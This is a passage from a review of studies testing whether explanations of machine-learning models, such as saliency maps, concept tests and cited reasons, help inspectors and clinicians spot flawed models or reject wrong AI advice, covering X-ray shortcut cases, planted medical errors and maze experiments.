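The researchers also asked 54 people, more than 80% of whom had experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw four dogs at a time with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. The table gives median ratings for three kinds of map. One of them, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the picture.

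| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Random training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The last two figures in the bottom row may be the wrong way round, since the appendix gives a mean of 1.31 for SmoothGrad.)

Testers also rejected a model with a random top layer and a model shown breeds it had never seen. In these cases, and with the random labels, they based this mostly on the models' wrong predictions, which anyone who knows the dog breeds could spot without a map. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might rely more on the maps in a task they know nothing about.

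The spurious backgrounds are the best test of the maps, because the test pictures had the same backgrounds as the training pictures, so the predicted breeds were presumably mostly right and gave little sign of the flaw. Most testers said the map did not highlight the part they expected, yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. With Integrated Gradients, the average rating was 3.05 for the flawed model and 2.81 for the sound one, so these maps did not help testers tell which model was flawed. The gradient maps did better, with averages of 2.35 for the flawed model and 3.88 for the sound one. But there was no group without maps, and some testers may have noticed the repeated backgrounds, such as the canyon behind every beagle, from the pictures alone.

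### Flaws the inspector doesn't suspect

When the researchers checked the maps for a spurious background, they knew what to look for. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. She has to check a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays before a hospital starts using it. The network relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, but nobody has told her to look for one.

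The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They marked the pictures of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as flawed if adding the mark to other pictures moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10%. They tested three types of explanation:

- **Feature attribution**, using four kinds of saliency map.
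- **Concept activation**, in which the inspector supplies examples of a concept, such as pictures with a tag, and a method called TCAV measures how much the concept affects a class's score.
- **Training-point ranking**, which lists the training pictures that most influenced the prediction for a given picture.

They scored the saliency maps by visual similarity again. These are the results for hand X-rays:

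| Comparison | Gradient, tag | Guided Backpropagation, tag | Gradient, blur | Guided Backpropagation, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw: flawed network's map of a marked picture, against a map of the mark alone (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern: flawed and sound networks' maps of an unmarked picture (high is bad) | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm: flawed and sound networks' maps of a marked picture (high is bad) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

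The maps highlighted a tag but not a blur. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the tag best, but it also highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it. This might be expected, because the method hardly depends on a network's upper layers.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of unmarked pictures don't reveal the flaw. The figures support this for Guided Backpropagation, but the gradient maps of the flawed and sound networks looked quite different, with a similarity of 0.37. Still, the engineer has no sound network to compare hers with, so she has no reason to think that its maps look wrong.

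TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the bones a radiologist would examine, the flawed and sound networks gave similar results. Training-point ranking brought up tagged pictures if the researchers started from a tagged picture. It could also falsely reassure people, who may take it as a good sign when the top-ranked pictures belong to the same class as the picture in question. The flawed networks did better on this measure than the sound ones.

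All three methods therefore depend on a choice the inspector makes beforehand. She has to look at a picture that contains the tag, or think of testing the tag as a concept. If 1% of pictures have the tag and she looks at 50 maps at random, the chance of seeing even one tagged picture is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. She must then realise that the highlighted tag is a problem. An experiment in which she already suspects the tag removes both difficulties, so success there is weak evidence that the methods would reveal flaws she doesn't suspect.

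The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model, again from 1 to 5. The table gives the medians.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
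|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. Unwarned people with SmoothGrad or TCAV still rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, so the explanations helped them somewhat. But a rating of 3 means undecided, and a company could easily go ahead with a model its testers are undecided about.

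### Guessing the classifier's wrong answer

In Shen and Huang's *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), saliency maps made crowd workers worse at understanding a classifier's mistakes. The 150 workers saw photographs that the classifier had mislabeled, along with the correct label, and had to guess which of five wrong labels it had given. The other four were picked at random from nearly 1,000 labels. Some workers also saw five saliency maps of each photograph.

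In one experiment, workers guessed right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without. Most of them took part in both conditions, with different photographs. In a stricter experiment, two separate groups saw the same 200 photographs. The group with maps scored 63%, and the group without them scored 73%. Almost all of this difference came from photographs of objects that resembled the wrong label, where accuracy was 66% with maps and 84% without. For these photographs, people could pick the option that looked most like the picture, and the maps may have distracted them from doing so.

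Maps also lowered accuracy from 59% to 41% where the classifier had apparently relied on the surroundings, for instance by answering "shower curtain" for a bathroom that had none. Maps should help explain these errors in particular, though there were only 18 such photographs. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people were worse at predicting a model's output when they saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of a picture without reference to the model than when they had no explanation. Shen and Huang's maps could have had a similar effect if they revealed little about the classifier's mistakes.

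The workers knew that every label was wrong, so the experiments tested whether maps help people understand errors, not whether the maps help people notice them.

### Hospital markings in X-rays

Explanations have helped expose shortcuts in real medical data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861.

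Zech and colleagues then trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from those two places. Heat maps showed that it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But the researchers already suspected that the pneumonia network was using the hospital as a shortcut. The maps don't prove that this network used the token, because they came from the one trained to identify the hospital. Removing the token wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues found other giveaways, such as one scanner's inverted colours, by looking through the X-rays themselves.

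Their best evidence came from planting the flaw. They made training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but divided the cases differently between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. This showed, without anyone interpreting a map, that networks use the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia.

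In other cases too, researchers already suspected the flaw they found. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) describes researchers who set out to investigate whether COVID-19 classifiers relied on shortcuts and used explanations to show that they did. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) discusses chest drains, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier can learn to recognise the drain and then miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, much as the pneumonia models treated the effects of good care as signs of low risk. Performance fell when the researchers left out images with drains. Researchers can run this test without AI explanations, but only if they think to check for drains.

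### Can newer methods find unsuspected flaws?

Researchers can test many possible shortcuts automatically instead of starting from a suspicion. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, removed one kind of object at a time from photographs and counted how often the predictions changed. Hiding the people changed a classifier's answer about tennis rackets 63% of the time, although a saliency map of one such photograph suggested that the person didn't matter. The user only has to read a ranked list and decide which patterns are spurious. But the method can only test objects that someone has outlined in the photographs, so it would miss a hospital tag if nobody had outlined it.

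Newer systems can name the features themselves. *S²COPE* (2026) describes one that examined skin images in which coloured patches often appear beside harmless growths. It produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" without being given any information about the patches, an advance on TCAV, which needs the inspector to supply the concept. After the researchers filtered out images with patches and retrained the classifier, the share of cancers it missed because of an added patch fell from 74.9% to 59.9%. But the researchers already knew about the patches and used that knowledge to choose which concepts to filter. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) instead describes a method that groups recurring shortcuts into a few maps for an auditor to inspect.

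Neither result shows that a person would recognise an unexpected feature as a flaw. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people mark spurious concepts in a classifier after reading instructions that explain shortcuts with an example of wolves and snow. The researchers had also added some suspect concepts to one of the lists.

Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested something closer to an unsuspected flaw. They showed 59 people a simulated AI's judgements of whether someone near a railway track was in danger, along with five other pictures illustrating what the AI had recognised. If all five had the same background as the original, that suggested the AI was relying on the scenery. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI wouldn't cope with new images.

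Participants rated the AI's performance at 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that chance could explain. Only 5 of the 59 participants clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred the same background. When the pictures showed the person at the wrong distance from the track, participants rated the AI higher if the background matched. They may have been judging whether the pictures resembled each other in ways that matter for danger, without considering what the AI had learned. Railway experts might do better, and nobody asked participants directly to look for a flaw.

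Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which concept-based explanations helped people detect biases, typically ones involving isolated features such as a watermark. One of these is the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, where only people who had been warned rejected the flawed model. The newer methods make it easier to show inspectors a feature they didn't suspect, but the finding that people needed a warning has not yet changed. A direct test would be to give unwarned inspectors a list of automatically discovered concepts and count how many object to the orange marker.

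## Clinicians given wrong recommendations with reasons attached

Clinicians should be better than people without special training at spotting a flawed recommendation, because they know which facts about a patient ought to matter. Several research teams have tested whether this knowledge, together with an explanation, helps clinicians reject a bad recommendation about a single patient.

### Choosing an antidepressant

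In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read 17 short descriptions of depressed patients and chose a drug for every patient. Five descriptions came without advice and served as the baseline. The other 12 each came with a recommendation that the researchers had written and labelled as the output of a machine-learning model. Eight of these recommendations were correct and four were wrong.

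Five senior specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). A participant's score was the specialists' most common rating of the drug they picked. The wrong recommendations were drugs rated 0. One was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure, though guidelines treat it as a less preferred option for such patients. The patient's description mentioned the heart disease, so a careful reader could spot the error without knowing anything about the model.

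Everyone saw recommendations with four kinds of support:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which said only that the advice was based on patients' diagnostic codes
- a feature-based explanation, which listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules from two experts, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients who can't sleep

The average score without advice was 0.357.

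| Support for the recommendation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Wrong advice lowered clinicians' scores overall (p = 0.0018). When the advice was wrong, their scores were significantly below the baseline with only one of the four kinds of support, the feature-based explanation (p = 0.004). Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations don't solve overreliance and can make it worse.

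The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Showing that feature-based explanations make matters worse requires comparing them with unexplained wrong advice, not with no advice. That difference is 0.298 − 0.262 = 0.036, with a rough 95% interval, calculated from the published figures, from about 0.03 in favour of the explanation to 0.10 against it. The prescribing rules came closest to undoing the harm, but their advantage of 0.029 over unexplained advice is no more certain. Each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of support, so the study had little power to rank the kinds of support.

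The clinicians also ignored much good advice. Always taking the top recommendation would have earned a score of 0.667, but they averaged 0.356 both with and without recommendations. Correct advice raised scores by only 0.027, which was not significant. Their confidence hardly changed, at 3.67 out of 5 without advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.62 with wrong advice.

### A heat map that pointed at the bones

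The feature-based explanations in the antidepressant study gave no sign that the model had gone wrong, but those in a 2023 *JAMA* paper by Jabbour and colleagues should have. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. For each patient with acute respiratory failure, the clinicians used the history, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray to judge the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as causes.

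ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the three biases the researchers built into AI models. One model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third did this for COPD whenever the X-ray had a particular image filter applied. Each participant saw one of these biased models, in three of the nine cases. Three other cases came with an unbiased model, two with no AI and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

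A random half of the clinicians also saw a heat map over the X-ray for every AI prediction. The map highlighted relevant parts of the lungs for the unbiased model, but for the model with the pneumonia bias it highlighted features that reveal age, such as low bone density. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team made this second map with a model they had trained to predict age and then presented as a predictor of pneumonia.

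The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reports the changes from the baseline accuracy of 73%. The last column is the baseline plus each change.

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 73% |
| Unbiased model, no explanation | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Unbiased model, heat map | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | about 62% |
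| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 | about 64% |

The researchers had predicted that the heat maps would partly restore accuracy. The maps recovered 2.2 of the 11.3 points, but this improvement was not significant. Even that small gain is doubtful evidence that anyone noticed the bias, because accuracy was also 1.5 points higher with the maps when the model was sound. Only 0.7 points of the gain are therefore specific to the biased models.

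Most of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing a disease the patient didn't have. One would expect this if the clinicians believed the models, since all three biases produced false alarms.

To use the heat map well, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is outside the lungs, infer that the prediction is based on something other than pneumonia, and discard it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the maps were obviously faulty and was surprised that they had almost no effect. The model's error was systematic, but the clinicians saw it one patient at a time and weren't told that the model might be biased. A rule that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80 is much easier to recognise in a curve showing how age affects the prediction, like the curves the Münster doctors reviewed before their model went into use.

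These figures also show how an AI can improve average accuracy although nobody catches its errors. Let $b$ be the share of patients for whom the prediction is biased. With heat maps, the AI helps on average if

$$4.4\,(1-b) > 9.1\,b,$$

which is true when $b$ is below about 33%. Without them, the limit is about 20%. The limits are rough because they rest on uncertain estimates. And an average gain would be little comfort to patients over 80, who would bear all the harm from the pneumonia bias.

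### Drug doses in intensive care

Doctors often disagree about the right dose for treating sepsis, so it is harder to say when they should follow advice than it is for a diagnosis, which researchers can check. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how much advice changed the doses doctors prescribed, not how often the doctors were right. On a computer, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients. They saw some patients without advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses plus a ranking of the features behind them.

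The AI's advice shifted fluid doses from the baseline by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one. It shifted vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. So the explanation did not visibly change how much the advice influenced doctors. They spent about as long on each patient with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), which suggests that many gave it little thought. Some said the features listed in the explanation made no physiological sense.

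None of this advice was deliberately wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), by the same team, tested unsafe advice in a more realistic setting. In a simulated ward, 19 intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while they examined a mannequin, read its chart and talked to a nurse played by a researcher. They prescribed the same two drugs, saw an AI's recommendation with four explanations on a large screen, and could then change their doses. Each doctor treated six patients, and for two of them the AI recommended an extreme overdose or underdose.

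Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase to the recommendation itself. The average for an explanation rose from 75 to 94 fixations, which was not statistically significant. But if each of the four explanations drew 19 more fixations, together they account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations. The study, with 19 doctors, is too small to rule out that people consult explanations more when advice looks odd.

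Doctors rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice. Their final vasopressor doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations and 0.04 away from the safe ones. But for fluid, the distances were similar, at 155 millilitres an hour for unsafe recommendations and 171 for safe ones. The doctors had all committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, and the unsafe doses were extreme by design, so they may have recognised that those doses were wrong without an explanation.

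The explanations could hardly have helped doctors tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones, because the researchers showed the same four explanations for a given patient in both cases. They did this to avoid needing many more groups, and they acknowledge it as a limitation. The experiment therefore shows that doctors can reject dangerous advice without help from explanations, but it provides little evidence about whether a more informative explanation would help them reject advice that is only slightly wrong.

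The doctors' opinions of explanations were a poor guide to their behavior. In the 2023 study, they rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who gave higher ratings didn't follow the explained advice more closely. In the simulated ward, the average rating was 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but doctors didn't look more at the explanations they rated as more useful. The doctors there also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's information as when looking at the patient, chart or monitor (23.7 versus 12.0 times a minute), and people usually blink more when they are concentrating less.

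### Faulty reasons for the same dose

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that the researchers built to recommend insulin doses. Its explanations came from a post-hoc method related to SHAP, which they adjusted until specialists found the explanations medically sensible. In part of the study, they varied the explanations and kept the advice the same, the reverse of the eye-tracking study.

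In the main test, eight clinicians chose doses for the same 40 patients on three occasions at least a week apart, first without AI, then with the AI's dose, and finally with both the dose and an explanation. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the explanation added. Their average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then 8.49. The fall in error from 1.01 to 0.89 was not significant. It is also hard to attribute to the explanations, because every clinician saw them last, after working on the same patients twice.

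For ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but replaced the explanation with a faulty one. They shuffled the features and their contributions, and experts checked that the result didn't happen to describe a rare but plausible situation. The clinicians didn't know about the change. The AI's benefit shrank and in some cases became a disadvantage. The effect was worst for the four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience.

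So these clinicians did respond to the content of an explanation, unlike most of those who saw Jabbour's heat maps. It is less clear whether they responded badly, because the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence. The score falls when nonsensical reasons make a clinician less confident in a sound dose, even though that is a sensible reaction. A clinician who recognises faulty reasoning will also sometimes reject an answer that happens to be right.

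The test also includes no wrong dose whose explanation shows why it is wrong, the case that matters most for catching errors. With only ten cases and eight clinicians, the test is better evidence that faulty explanations can do harm than of how much harm they do.

### Do any reasons help clinicians reject bad advice?

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues with several kinds of explanation, including some written by a language model. The explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, but experienced primary care doctors resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. This suggests that expertise helped, but comparing doctors with lay people can't show that the doctors rejected errors better with explanations than without them.

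In another dermatology study, by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied little on the AI overall, and more on its correct advice than on its wrong advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts this with its own participants, mostly nurses, who accepted half of the wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less on average.

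A reason that looks checkable may be especially persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers also compared answers that came with a supporting citation with answers that didn't:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
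|---|---|---|
| Doctor starts out wrong, advice is right: adopts the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor starts out right, advice is wrong: resists the advice | 92% | 35% |

Without a citation, doctors adopted 34% of the right advice and 8% of the wrong advice, a gap of 26 percentage points. With a citation, they adopted 77% and 65%, a gap of 12 points. Doctors therefore accepted much more of both kinds of advice when it had a citation, and were less able to tell them apart. But the advice with citations and the advice without them answered different questions, and wrong answers that have a supporting citation may simply be harder to recognise as wrong.

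Other studies found that explanations add little to the advice itself. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map, but the gain from adding the map was not significant. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% thought it important for an AI to explain its diagnosis. Across the kinds of explanation they tested, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the explanations raised or lowered trust.

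### Why expertise didn't reliably protect

Part of the reason is that these experts often didn't know the right answer. The antidepressant prescribers scored 0.357 out of 1 without advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 228 physicians, those without AI advice chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions. Someone unsure of the answer has no firm belief for the advice to contradict, so a plausible reason can be enough to persuade them.

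Experience helps with some tasks. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
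|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still made errors in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have known which radiologists would resist wrong suggestions.

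In the antidepressant study, clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning were less accurate and more confident. Those who said they were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Knowing that models take shortcuts gives a doctor a reason to be suspicious, but most of the recommendations were correct, so general scepticism lowered accuracy, and these clinicians needed a way to tell which recommendations to doubt.

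The explanations rarely gave clinicians a clue that the recommendation was wrong. An explanation can list four true and relevant facts from a patient's history but leave out the one that rules out the recommended drug. Clinicians given wrong advice scored highest when the explanation was a set of prescribing rules, perhaps because the rules included reasons against drugs as well as for them, though the difference in scores may not be real. The heat maps did contain a clue, but to recognise it, clinicians had to understand how models fail as well as lung disease.

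### From the vignette to the ward

All of these experiments used written cases, recorded images or a mannequin. Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation this way by showing the same patient and the same wrong advice with and without it, but the results are much less informative about how often clinicians would follow wrong advice at work.

The experiments differ from clinical practice in ways that make them look too pessimistic. On a ward, doctors can examine the patient again, ask a colleague, or see that a drug isn't working and change it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports experiments with physicians, adds that clinicians normally know the patient's history and the course of the illness, and can choose among more than two actions. Clinicians also have more at stake in practice than the antidepressant prescribers did in their experiment, for which they received a $20 gift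 card.

Other differences, though, should make errors easier to catch in these studies than on a ward. A vignette puts the relevant facts on one page, while on a ward they may be scattered through a long record. Time pressure and heavy workloads may encourage automation bias, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* notes. Planted errors are also far more common than errors from a well-tested product should be. A third of the antidepressant recommendations were wrong, which gives people more reason to stay alert than months of mostly good advice would.

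Nobody can ethically plant dangerous advice about real patients. A hospital could instead show explanations for a random half of its AI's recommendations and wait for natural errors, but it would wait a long time. Suppose clinicians catch 40% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 50% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 384$$

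wrong recommendations. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, that takes about 15,400 patients, and someone would have to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong. By planting the errors, Jacobs and colleagues could put about 880 wrong recommendations in front of clinicians whom they had recruited in two days.

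## Reviews, exam questions and mazes: explanations and the cost of checking

Many of the clinicians who received wrong recommendations had no quick way to check them, even with an explanation. Other researchers have used simpler tasks with definite answers, which let them test hundreds of online workers and vary how hard the advice is to check.

### An AI about as accurate as its users

Several early studies found that people make better decisions with AI advice that comes with explanations than they do alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI scored 87% on its own.

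Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI did about equally well. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was mostly positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people working alone scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. In the main experiment, each condition of each task had about 100 people, who learned after every question whether they were right.

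One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and some of them also saw one of these explanations:

- reasons for the recommended answer
- reasons for the two likeliest answers
- an adaptive version, which gave reasons for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low

For the reviews, the reasons were highlighted words or phrases from LIME or, in one condition, from a researcher. For the LSAT, they were arguments of a sentence or two. The researchers adapted the arguments for the right answers from a study guide and wrote similar ones for the wrong answers.

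On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence. The AI alone scored 84%, so people with the AI did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. Adding reasons for the recommended answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). On the other tasks too, people with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone in every condition, but no explanation significantly improved on showing the confidence.

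On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people shown reasons for the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations make people more likely to accept advice whether or not it is correct. The book review results fit this conclusion less well, because people given wrong advice were 5% more accurate with the reasons than with confidence alone. The researchers suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to be wary of it.

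Confidence scores were hard to improve on because they already pointed to most of the errors. Of the AI's 8 mistakes on the beer reviews, 7 were among the 25 reviews where it was less confident. Someone who accepted its answers on the other 25 would get 24 right. If she judged the less certain ones herself and got 82% of them right, her total would be 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. People with confidence scores also got 89%, although they may not have used this method, and the uncertain reviews may be harder than average. That left little for explanations to add beyond exposing the one mistake the AI made with high confidence.

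In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) did not show participants confidence scores, which gave explanations more opportunity to help. The 300 participants judged either whether people in census data had high incomes or whether defendants in the COMPAS data had reoffended. A third had no AI, a third saw the AI's predictions, and a third saw both the predictions and a rule naming a few facts that were enough to produce each one.

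People predicted incomes more accurately with the AI's predictions than without them, but adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). Neither the predictions nor the rule significantly helped people predict reoffending. People followed the AI somewhat more often when it was right than when it was wrong, with or without the rule. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, these researchers found no sign that explanations made people follow the AI more. People didn't take noticeably longer with the rule either, so many may have paid it little attention. Only 14 of the 200 people with an AI were more accurate than the AI, and 10 of those 14 hadn't seen the rule.

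### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues think many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). People can accept the AI's advice without effort, or they can solve the task themselves or check the advice. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort against the benefit of being right, though not necessarily consciously.

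To put this more exactly, let $B$ be the value of a right answer, $p$ the chance that the AI is right, $s$ the effort of solving the problem and $c$ the effort of checking the explanation. Assume that solving and checking always work. The three options are then worth

$$\text{accept: } pB, \qquad \text{solve: } B-s, \qquad \text{check: } B-c-(1-p)s.$$

The last term is there because someone who finds a mistake still has to solve the problem. In an invented example, a right answer earns 50 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Solving an easy maze takes effort worth 3 cents, and a hard one 30 cents. Checking the AI's route takes 2 cents' worth of effort if it is drawn on the maze and 10 cents' worth if it is written out as directions.

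| | Accept | Solve alone | Check, then solve if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, drawn route | 40 | 47 | 47.4 |
| Hard maze, drawn route | 40 | 20 | 42 |
| Hard maze, written directions | 40 | 20 | 34 |

In the easy maze, the drawn route adds almost nothing, because people can solve the maze themselves. In the hard maze, they would accept the AI's answer if they had no explanation or only the written directions, but with the drawn route their best choice is to check it. If a right answer earned only 1 cent, accepting the AI's answer would be best in every row.

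Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account on 731 people in five experiments. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall.

Without explanations, people accepted more wrong advice on medium mazes than on easy ones. Drawn routes made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but on hard ones they led people to accept less wrong advice. People given written directions accepted more wrong advice than people given drawn routes, and about as much as people given no explanation. In another experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per right answer. Both the larger bonus and drawn routes reduced how much wrong advice they accepted.

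The researchers also measured how much people valued the explanations. They repeatedly offered 76 people a choice between 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and a smaller payment for a maze with one, adjusting the smaller payment after each choice. People gave up more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for a drawn route than for written directions.

These experiments show that an explanation can help people reject wrong advice without any warning or special instructions. But the conditions were ideal, because every wrong answer came with visible proof that it was wrong. In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted any wrong advice. A program that can detect the crossing and change the color could also reject the route before anyone sees it. A simple program could do the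 same for the ordinary drawn routes by checking whether the line crosses a wall.

The account also fits the earlier results on reviews and the LSAT. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging a review may be too easy for an explanation to save much effort, while the LSAT explanations were too complicated to check easily. They didn't test these suggestions, and it is easy to say after the fact that a task was too easy or an explanation too hard. Researchers could instead predict whether an explanation would help by measuring how long people take to solve a problem and to check the explanation.

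### A route can prove an answer

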